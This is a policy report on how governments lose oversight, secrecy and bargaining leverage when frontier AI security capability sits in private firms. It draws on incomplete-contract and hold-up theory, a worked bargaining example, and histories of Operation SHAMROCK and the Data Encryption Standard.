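# What governments lose when frontier security capability sits in private firms

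## What security capability is and who holds it now

Security capability is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software, to break or design ciphers, and to defend systems against these attacks. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Attackers most value zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and the signature schemes that prove who sent a message.

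For most of the twentieth century, the people best at security work were government employees. By 2026, much of this capability had moved to a handful of American companies that train frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Claude Project Glasswing*, published by Anthropic, one of these companies, attributes the security skill of the Claude Mythos Preview model to a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Companies competing to sell models that program better therefore also get models that are better at hacking, even if they never set out to build hacking tools.

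### What a state gained by building its own tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, is the best-known example of the older arrangement. It intercepts and reads foreign communications, which means breaking ciphers and getting into other people's computers. It also protects the government's classified systems, decides which ciphers may guard them, and has advised the civilian body whose standards many businesses follow. These jobs conflict because the agency's attackers want flaws left open and its defenders want them closed. When the agency finds a flaw itself, someone inside the government decides whether to keep it open or have it closed.

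Holding the best tools in-house helped a state in three ways. The first was oversight, the power of legislatures, courts, inspectors and the public to learn what an agency does with a capability and to correct it. Agencies took orders and reported through a chain of command, and the legislature funded them. This often worked badly. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the NSA had for decades been collecting copies of Americans' international telegrams. Still, the committee could have the agency's director testify in public, and Congress could restrict such surveillance by law, as it did in 1978.

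Secrecy is control over who knows that a capability or a weakness exists. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, about twenty years after academics had found and published the same idea. An employer that controls the staff, the building and the criminal penalties for talking can keep a secret for that long, but it cannot stop outsiders from making the same discovery.

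Leverage is one party's ability to change another's conduct because the other has poor alternatives or something to fear. It depends largely on each side's outside option, meaning what that side gets if they reach no agreement. A state with its own codebreakers could refuse a supplier's terms and carry on working. It could also share results with less capable allies and ask for something in return.

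### How a hosted model differs from a machine or a disk

Once a government had bought a cipher machine, the maker could not read the messages sent through it, alter it remotely or take it back, unless the maker had rigged the device. Much the same was true of a program on a disk.

A frontier model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Customers send text, such as a program's source code and a request to look for flaws, over the internet to computers run by the developer or one of its cloud partners, and receive the answer the same way. They pay by the token, a fragment of a word. After participants had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received, through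 its own interface or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

A company that runs a model for its customers can see how they use it. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the trade outlet VKTR reported that the company would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic arriving through other firms' platforms. The aim is to catch attacks spread over many requests, and Anthropic said it would not train its models on the data. This retention is a compliance matter for a bank but more sensitive for an intelligence agency, because anyone who saw a list of the software the agency was examining would learn a good deal about its targets.

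The seller can also change what the customer gets. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone may use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations have to apply for, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When those safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, the system often passes it to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. How much security capability a customer gets therefore depends on a setting the customer does not control, and if the firm closes the account, the customer has no copy of the model.

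A government that pays for access does not get it exclusively. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gives unrestricted access to its strongest security models only to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these users as security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that because the US military mostly rents its AI, it has limited capacity to control or oversee the models that guide its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, but their description of renting matches the firms' own terms. They note that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on classified military networks. A developer may well see less of what happens on those networks than on its public service, but the government still relies on the developer to train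 and improve the model.

### Who holds what in December 2026

Three American companies offer the strongest security models: Anthropic with Claude Mythos, OpenAI with GPT-6 Cyber, and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, whose code specialists have been inspecting for years. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that almost all of the relatively few technical experts also work in the private sector. A government agency that wanted to train a rival model would therefore have to hire from the firms it was trying to do without.

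The NSA and its counterparts keep secret most of what they have built for themselves. They may have tools that match or beat the commercial ones at some tasks, and their silence is not evidence for or against this.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading closed models. A government can run one on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on its index of security skill, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The lag in general capability was shorter, averaging four months in the first part of 2026 on Epoch AI's broader index. Six months is short compared with the length of a government contract, but it is long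 enough to matter if an opponent has the newer model and is looking for flaws in the same software.

Developers of open-weight models also choose what to release. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). A state that relies on free models as a fallback therefore also depends on private companies' decisions about what those models can do.

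Vetted defenders get access to the strongest closed models through programmes run by the firms. Anthropic began one, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company judged Mythos Preview too risky for general release and gave it instead to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The named partners include no government body, though Anthropic was in talks with US officials about the model's capabilities.

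In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including many in power, water and healthcare. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other developers would have models of the same class within six to twelve months. In October Anthropic folded Glasswing into a three-tier scheme, described in Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. The Red Team tier adds authorised mock attacks and admits only organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and allows a small group to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic vets that group jointly with the US government. Everyone else uses public models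 that, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), "block most cyber work".

OpenAI unveiled its Daybreak programme on 12 May 2026, building on an earlier scheme named Trusted Access for Cyber (Turner, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, 2026). Its first level, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as reviewing code, and its second, Daybreak Red, is for simulated attacks and similar jobs that need closer supervision. In August OpenAI brought in 16 security and consulting companies, including IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike, which may use the models on behalf of their clients. Access to the models stays with the approved partner and does not pass to the client (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A public utility that hires one of these companies therefore relies on a partner that itself relies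 on OpenAI for access. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, went first to a select group of Red customers. Google has a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its usual security restrictions.

OpenAI decides who gets into Daybreak Red, although it has written that it does not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (quoted in CyberScoop).

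The US government has jurisdiction over the firms that hold frontier security capability and has been using it, while most other governments can only ask for access. Soon after Glasswing began, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have demanded Anthropic's restraint and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The first claim was a fair description of American law in April. The second is weaker now, since the US government later issued an export control directive suspending access to two newer Anthropic models. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* also cites reports that the administration resisted a plan to admit another 70 organisations to Glasswing. It adds that European allies were sidelined and were asking why a private American company was making decisions that so heavily affected their security.

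### Whether governments can lose what they never had

One may object that all this talk of loss is confused. No government built Mythos and then mislaid it. Kim (2026), in *Nobody’s Blueprint*, supplies the history on which the objection rests. The internet began in 1969 as a Defense Department project, and for two decades public agencies set its research agenda and defined its protocols, so that when companies arrived they were building on public foundations. Frontier AI went the other way. Its commercial promise was visible early, the data, talent and computing power already belonged to a few technology firms, and those firms built the foundations themselves. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024, by the Stanford figures that Kim cites. On this telling governments have missed an opportunity, which is a different complaint from having lost a possession.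 (Kim herself does speak of loss: governments that are absent from the foundations of a technology lose sight of where it is going.)

Toh and Mullins also support the objection. They write that the US government was already handing weapons development to contractors by the end of the 1970s, and did so faster in the 1980s and 1990s. If they are right, dependence on private suppliers is decades old and AI is only the latest instance.

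In this report, governments "lose" when they have less oversight, secrecy or leverage over security capability than they had when they held the best cryptography themselves. They can lose these things even though they never owned the technology that private firms now hold, because they used to do the same work themselves. States found flaws and broke ciphers with people and tools under their own command, and they kept the results secret.

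Loss in this sense is relative, so a government with a Mythos subscription may be far better at finding flaws than it was in 2015 and still have lost, because others can buy the same skill and the seller can see, alter or stop what the government does with it. The definition's weak point is its baseline. States bought cipher equipment from private firms throughout the Cold War, and from the 1970s academics published discoveries that agencies would have preferred to keep secret. If the old position was weaker than its reputation suggests, the loss is smaller than it looks, or much of it happened long before anyone trained a frontier model.

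Several kinds of evidence bear on how large the loss is. Economic theory about whether to make or buy something can identify the conditions that weaken a buyer's position, but not how much they weaken it. The record of firms that sold cryptography to states after 1945 can be used to check the baseline and to see whether private supply reduced governments' oversight or secrecy in the past. American attempts to control encryption between 1976 and 2000 test whether law can win back a capability once outsiders have it. Published capability tests compare firms' models with each other and with human experts, but they allow comparison with state agencies only as far as the agencies disclose what they can do. The richest material on leverage is in the court filings and contracts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began when the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic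 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The suspension of access to Anthropic's two models also bears on leverage, in this case between Washington and the foreign customers who had come to rely on them. The records of who reported which software flaw to whom, and when, are the most direct evidence on secrecy.

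## What economic theory predicts when a state buys what it used to make

An agency can tell its own codebreakers to drop one target and take up another, but if it buys the same work from a firm, it can insist only on what the contract covers. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the point that a politician who could write a complete contract would get the same result from a contractor as from public employees. Real contracts are incomplete because they leave out situations that later matter. The right to decide what happens in those situations, which economists call a residual control right, normally belongs to whoever owns the asset, such as a prison, a hospital or a set of model weights.

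### When incomplete contracts favour buying

In Hart and colleagues' model, a government wants a service, and a manager runs the facility that provides it. The manager is either a public employee or a private contractor who owns the facility. Once the contract is signed, the manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, but the contract can specify neither. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Improving quality adds β(i), net of the running costs of the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money.

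Society does best if the manager adds effort until the net benefit of the last unit equals its cost. This means c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime marks the gain or damage from a little more effort.

A private contractor can cut costs without anyone's approval, and the government bears the resulting loss of quality. The contractor therefore cuts too much, continuing until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar (c′(e) = 1, where c(e) is the saving from effort e). Improving quality pays the contractor only if the government agrees to a higher price. If the two sides split the gain equally, the contractor stops too soon, when another dollar of effort would still add two dollars of value (½β′(i) = 1, where β(i) is the value added by effort i).

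A public manager needs permission for any change, so the manager has to take the damage from cost cutting into account. But the manager has less to gain from good ideas than a contractor does, because the government can hire a replacement and keep part of the benefit. If λ is the share of the benefit that would disappear with the manager, the manager chooses effort on cost cutting so that (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and effort on quality so that (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. The public manager works as hard on quality as a contractor would only if λ = 1, meaning that nobody else could carry out the ideas.

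In this model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Contracting out is clearly better if cutting costs does little harm to quality. It is also better if there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. In-house provision is better if the harm to quality nearly cancels the savings and either contractors have no real advantage in improving quality or improving it matters little.

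*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes the assumption that public managers are easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to soft budgets, which a government tops up when money runs out. Which explanation is right matters for security work, where CSIS found that experts are scarce. If incentives are weak because managers are easy to replace, an agency staffed by people who are very hard to replace should innovate almost as well as a firm, but having scarce staff will not help if the cause is soft budgets.

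### Buying the tool and keeping the decisions

Hart and colleagues apply their model to several public services. They favour buying weapons, because a government can write performance requirements into the contract and because innovation is very important. For foreign policy, they favour keeping the work in-house, because nobody can list in advance what a foreign ministry will have to do. A government that contracted this work out would have to renegotiate whenever it changed its policy.

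An agency can test whether a frontier model used for security work finds flaws in a sample of programs, much as it can test a missile. But deciding how to use the model is closer to foreign policy, because targets, allies and emergencies change. The theory therefore suggests buying the tool and keeping decisions about its use inside government. That is hard with a hosted model, because the firm keeps some of those decisions.

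A government may not need full ownership. Hart and colleagues note that the right to use an asset can matter more than legal title to it. A company that leases a state-owned prison has the residual control rights during the lease. Similarly, an agency licensed to run a model's weights on its own computers would make most day-to-day decisions itself, although it would still need the firm for the next model.

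Their most extreme case is a private company that holds a country's nuclear weapons under contract. In an emergency, the company could withhold them until the government paid an enormous sum. A general might try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. The government would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, and by then it might be too late.

The theory is probably too optimistic about oversight. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see how good the service is, even if it cannot prove this in court. One of their own examples shows how this assumption can fail. In June 1995, a riot broke out at a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. The agency reported that ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with government officials on site. The agency also failed to enforce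 the contract as well as it could have. A customer of a hosted model may see even less, because it may be unable to tell whether the firm has changed the model from one day to the next.

### Loyalty as something contracts secure badly

In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018) separates theories about setting the right incentives in advance from his own approach, which is about how the parties manage their relationship after signing a contract. He puts property rights theory, which Hart and his co-authors build on, in the first group.

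Oliver Williamson applied his approach to government in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), arguing that some work, which he called sovereign, needs "probity", meaning loyalty and honesty in carrying it out. His main example was foreign affairs. A contract can require loyalty, but a court can do little to enforce it, and the damage may be irreparable by the time anyone discovers the disloyalty. Public agencies encourage loyalty through secure careers, close administrative control and pay that depends little on results, but these arrangements also make them slow and expensive. Williamson therefore recommended public agencies only as a last resort. *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services* (Dagdeviren and Robertson, 2015) calls this his central proposition.

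Codebreaking seems a good candidate for sovereign work. A state needs its codebreakers to keep quiet for decades, even after they leave or if someone offers them money. A private firm's employees may be just as patriotic, but the firm also has duties to its shareholders and to customers in other countries. If its model finds a flaw for an intelligence agency in software that another customer uses, the firm cannot fully serve both.

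Dagdeviren and Robertson object that Williamson's framework is underdeveloped, deals mostly with sovereign administration and does not suit services such as water supply. Their objection about scope is weak here because codebreaking is close to the work Williamson had in mind. A more serious problem is that loyalty is hard to measure and public employment does not guarantee it. Aldrich Ames, a career CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years. A state can also avoid choosing between an agency and an independent supplier by secretly owning the supplier, as the CIA and West German intelligence did with the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

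### Hold-up

A hold-up happens when one party has committed itself to a deal and the other uses this to demand better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now claim that business is bad and push the price down almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by leaving. Up to $2,000 a day is at risk. Klein and colleagues called this sum an appropriable quasi-rent, and Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, called the danger "hold-up" potential.

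The press owner can also hold up the publisher, for instance by claiming that the press has broken down or needs costly maintenance. An enforceable contract does not remove the danger, because a newspaper loses so much if it cannot print while the case is in court that even an illegal threat to pull out the press can work. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, which can wait to print, generally do not. An agency dealing with a break-in is in the newspaper's position, while one checking old code over a year is more like the book publisher.

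An agency commits itself to a model when it connects the model to classified data, trains staff to use it and rewrites its procedures around it. Much of that effort would be wasted if the agency changed supplier. The firm also commits itself if it builds a version for secure government networks that nobody else wants to buy, and either side can then exploit the other.

People who fear a hold-up spend money to protect themselves. They pay for standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having, and they avoid investments that tie them to one partner. For a government, the standby could be a contract with a second firm or an open-weight model on its own computers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights are the form of AI that a government can control best. This is a good argument for an open-weight standby, but such a standby covers only the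 work those weights can do. Grogan also claims that open models have reached the frontier, but Epoch AI's figures contradict this for security work.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962) argues in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A's power over B, meaning how much A can demand of B, equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much it wants something A controls, and falls the more easily B can get the same thing elsewhere.

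The sociologist Emerson regarded power as a property of a relationship, so a firm may have a lot of power over one agency and very little over another that has a good substitute. When a firm and an agency depend on each other, each still has power over the other and can make it do things it dislikes. A firm can also have power without using it, so several years of smooth dealings between an agency and its supplier do not prove that the agency had good alternatives.

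A government's dependence on a firm in one area can also give the firm power in another. A government that needs a firm's model to defend its networks may hesitate to regulate that firm strictly, even if nobody at the firm makes a threat.

Emerson lists four ways for the weaker party to improve its position. For an agency that depends on a firm, they would be:

- wanting the firm's product less;
- finding other sources;
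- making the firm value the relationship more, for instance through prestige or larger contracts;
- reducing the firm's alternatives.

Emerson has coalitions in mind for the last of these, and allied governments could form one by buying together. A state can also coerce a firm, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic in 2026.

### A worked example of bargaining

In a hypothetical example, the best model is worth 100 to an agency and costs the firm 10 to supply, so a deal creates a total gain of 90. If talks fail, the agency can use the second-best model, which is worth 70 after subtracting its price. Switching costs 20, so the agency's outside option is worth 50. The firm's outside option is worth 0.

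Hart and colleagues use Nash bargaining with equal shares, a common rule for such cases. Each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is the extra value a deal creates compared with no deal. Here the surplus is 90 − 50 = 40, so each side gets 20 more than its outside option. The firm must cover its cost of 10 and make 20, so the price is 30. The agency keeps 100 − 30 = 70.

Now suppose that switching is free. The agency's outside option rises to 70 and the surplus shrinks to 90 − 70 = 20. The firm makes 10, so the price falls to 20. The agency saves 10 without switching. It would therefore be willing to pay up to 10 for a standby arrangement that made switching free, even if it never used the arrangement.

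Now suppose switching again costs 20, but the state can inflict a loss of 60 on a firm that refuses to supply. The firm's outside option is now −60 and the state's is 50, for a total of −10. The surplus is therefore 90 − (−10) = 100, and each side gets 50. The firm ends up with −60 + 50 = −10. Since supplying the model costs 10, the price must be 0, which the firm accepts because refusing would cost it 60.

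| Case | Agency's outside option | Firm's outside option | Surplus | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Switching costs 20 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Switching is free | 70 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| State can inflict a loss of 60 | 50 | −60 | 100 | 0 |
| Same threat, but carrying it out costs the state 40 | 10 | −60 | 140 | 20 |

A threat is weaker if carrying it out also hurts the state, as the last row shows. Punishing the firm might, for example, deprive other departments of its products. If this costs the state 40, its outside option falls from 50 to 10. The surplus is then 90 − (10 − 60) = 140, the firm ends up with −60 + 70 = 10, and the price is 20. If the punishment cost the state 60, the price would be 30, the same as with no threat.

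All this assumes that the firm believes the threat. Once talks have failed, punishing the firm costs the state 40 and still leaves the state without the model. A firm that expects the state to back down can ignore the threat and hold out for 30. The state may still carry out the threat if it wants other suppliers to take future threats seriously.

Threats also affect whether firms want to supply the state. Suppose a firm must first spend 15 on a version for classified networks. At a price of 30 it makes 20 on the sale, for a net gain of 5. At a price of 20 it loses 5 overall, and at a price of 0 it loses 25. A firm that foresees either of the lower prices will want the 15 in advance or will not build the product. Even free switching, which involves no coercion, can therefore discourage useful investment. If the state can punish only firms that already work for it, fewer will start. If it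 can punish any firm, developers have a reason to move abroad or to avoid building what the state might demand. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about countries where investors cannot rely on the government to respect property rights.

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules. The research predates the blacklisting of Anthropic, so it does not show how firms respond to coercion.

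### The case for buying

Buying can still be the better choice for a state. In the example, the agency keeps 70 when it buys at a price of 30. If it developed an equally good model itself and running the model also cost 10, it would keep 90 minus the cost of development, so it would do better than buying only if development cost less than 20. Grogan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million and that models then in development would cost about $1 billion. A firm can spread this cost over its commercial customers, while an agency that built a model only for itself would have to pay all of it. Grogan argues that costs did not need to rise so steeply. If that is right, developing a model is more feasible for a state than these figures suggest.

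But commercial customers also weaken the state's position. Hart and colleagues assume that the government is the supplier's only possible customer. An AI developer with many other customers can survive losing a government contract, so it depends less on the state than a typical weapons maker does.

Buying is also likely to be faster. Bowne describes the Pentagon as well behind the commercial sector in adopting AI, so an agency that built its own models might end up with full control of models that were already out of date. Innovation is another argument for buying, because contractors in Hart and colleagues' model usually have more incentive than public employees to improve quality.

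Competition helps a buyer by improving its outside option. If the second-best model were worth 85 instead of 70, with switching still costing 20, the price in the example would fall from 30 to 22.5. Three American companies sell strong security models, so this may be a real advantage. But Hart and colleagues point out that a government could also switch between competing public providers, so competition is not in itself an argument for private ownership.

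The choice also depends on how well the government behaves. Corruption weakens the case for contracting out, because a politician may be able to get a larger bribe for selling a facility cheaply than for appointing its manager. But politicians can also use public agencies to give jobs to their supporters, and this patronage strengthens the case for contracting out.

### Why the theory gives directions and not sizes

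The theory predicts which way a price or an incentive should move, but not how far. Hart and colleagues assume that nobody can measure the service's benefit to society, so their model cannot predict how much quality a government loses by contracting out. Emerson leaves exactly how need and alternatives combine to produce dependence to empirical research. An agency might be able to estimate its own switching costs, but it would find it harder to quantify loyalty or the loss of a secret.

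The equal split of the surplus is also an assumption. Suppose the firm gets three quarters of the surplus instead of half, perhaps because it can wait longer. With a switching cost of 20, the price is then 40 instead of 30. Threatening the firm with a loss of 60 still lowers the price, but only to 25. At that price the firm makes a profit of 15, compared with a loss of 10 under equal shares.

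## How firms supplied cryptography to states, 1945 to 2015

States relied on private companies for cryptography long before frontier models existed. Telegraph companies handed American codebreakers the messages they wanted to read. IBM designed the cipher that protected American banks, and a Swiss firm sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Five questions help compare these arrangements: who designed the product, who knew its weaknesses, what the state could still do for itself, who could check, and how the arrangement ended. The answers also show how strong governments' position was when their own agencies led the field.

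### The telegraph companies and Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American military censors saw every international telegram, but their legal power to do so was due to end with the war. In August 1945 the Army's codebreaking service, a forerunner of the NSA, sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep handing over foreign governments' messages. The Senate's Church Committee gives the fullest account of what followed in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976).

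An official at ITT refused outright. Army representatives went to Western Union, which agreed, and then returned to ITT to suggest that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT gave in, and RCA was also willing. All three companies made their cooperation conditional in some way on the Attorney General's view of the law. Their own lawyers had advised against taking part because the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph staff from divulging messages.

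The committee found no proof that the Attorney General gave his approval in 1945, but the copying began within weeks. In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 he tried to get Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but Forrestal's department did not want a debate on the Senate floor and dropped the matter. His successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the investigating committee found no sign that the companies asked for them again.

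At first, clerks sorted the telegrams by hand, and the volume limited what they could look for. Then RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search that traffic by computer for particular names. Other agencies supplied the names, which came to include Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. In the later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The switch to tape had greatly widened what the state could do, but nobody renegotiated the arrangement. The companies believed that the agency was extracting only foreign targets' messages, but they never asked, and the NSA did not correct them.

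The government controlled the codebreaking, but there was little oversight of it. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, supervised the programme, with one manager below him. He told the committee that, as far as he knew, no president after Truman had heard of it. The companies knew little more, and when Western Union staff asked an NSA courier in 1968 what the microfilm machine on their premises was for, he replied that he came from the Department of Defense and did not know.

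In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls how hard it was to investigate the NSA for the Church Committee. The Senate committees that funded the NSA had budget figures but nothing on oversight. The breakthrough came from CIA papers that mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The Secretary of Defense ended the programme on 15 May 1975. The NSA attributed this to the programme's falling value and the growing risk of exposure. On 6 November, Senator Church read out a report naming the three companies involved, over President Ford's objections.

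Snider had wanted to withhold the companies' names. He predicted that the companies would be sued and that other firms would stop helping the intelligence agencies. The companies were sued, but he later concluded that cooperation had continued, with more lawyers involved and with written agreements. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required court orders for much of the agencies' surveillance inside the United States. It also protected carriers from lawsuits if they acted on a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General. The telegraph companies had wanted very similar protection in the 1940s.

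Exposure in 1975 produced a real legal limit on the NSA, but it did not guarantee that a later administration would respect it. Snider, by then the CIA's inspector general, wrote in the late 1990s that the agency had since been scrupulous about Americans' communications. But *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) cites the *New York Times* report of December 2005 that President Bush had let the NSA monitor calls without going to court.

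### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM, which had been working on encryption for cash machines, submitted a design. The bureau needed help judging a cipher's strength, so it asked the NSA. In 1977 a version of IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses also adopted.

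DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, using a secret 56-bit key. In each of sixteen rounds, it mixes half of those 64 bits with part of the key, passes the result through eight small lookup tables known as S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Critics suspected that the NSA had shortened the key so that it could try every possibility, and that it had hidden a trapdoor in the S-boxes, whose design principles IBM would not fully disclose.

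The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and reported in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so outsiders could not check its findings. The following year the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said publicly that the allegation of tampering to weaken the cipher was "totally false".

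Inman's denial was misleading about the key length. According to an internal NSA history declassified decades later, the agency tried to get IBM to reduce the key from 64 bits to 48 (cited in Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The NSA and IBM compromised on 56. Inman has since acknowledged that the agency wanted a cipher strong enough to protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break it.

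Those few bits mattered because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. A 48-bit key has 1/256 as many, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. A 1976 National Bureau of Standards workshop estimated that a machine able to try every DES key in about a day would cost tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990.

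In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a DES message with a machine that, according to Landau, cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. Trying every key would have taken about nine days, but the machine found the right one after 56 hours, a quarter of the way through the search. It could have tried every 48-bit key in under an hour, while trying every 64-bit key would have taken six and a half years.

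The suspicion about the S-boxes was wrong. Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew by 1974 of a powerful attack that academics had not yet published. The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, tracks the difference between two messages as the cipher encrypts them.

DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If a and b are the corresponding bits of two messages and k is a bit of the key, then

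(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so an attacker who knows how two messages differ also knows how they differ after the key has been mixed in. The S-boxes then add uncertainty, because the same input difference can produce several output differences. But if one output difference is much more common than the others, the attacker can guess the path of the difference through all the rounds and use it to work out parts of the key.

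IBM's designers therefore limited how common any such outcome could be. Any given input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs to an S-box, and the designers allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference, so a guess about one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. If the guesses are roughly independent, a path through n S-boxes has a probability of at most (¼)ⁿ, which for twenty S-boxes is about one in a trillion. Other design rules forced any path to pass through many S-boxes. As a result, an attacker would have to choose more than 100 trillion messages and get the target's machine to encrypt them.

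Coppersmith explains that IBM kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. The secret lasted about sixteen years, until academics, the best known being Biham and Shamir, published the method around 1990. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that they learned of IBM's earlier knowledge only shortly before the book went to the publisher.

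The state was in a strong position with DES. Although IBM designed the cipher, the state could judge the design better than almost anyone outside the company and could influence the key length. But for almost two decades, the NSA could not prove that it had left the S-boxes sound without revealing the secret attack they were meant to resist.

### Researchers who had agreed to nothing

Unlike IBM, university researchers had not agreed to keep anything secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. They had worked it out without any secret material, but the NSA regarded it as classified. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that such articles might break arms export rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had acted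 on his own.

Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, he also told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman was due to present new work with two of his students at a conference that October. The lawyer advised that a tenured professor could cope with a prosecution better than a student. Hellman therefore gave the talks himself while the students stood beside him on stage, and none of them was prosecuted.

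Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, first sought a law to restrict cryptography research, similar to the existing one for nuclear weapons research. The proposal had no political support. The American Council on Education then convened a study group at the NSA's request, and in 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, reports that only one of the group's twenty or so members disagreed. He was George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose patent application the NSA had earlier tried to keep secret.

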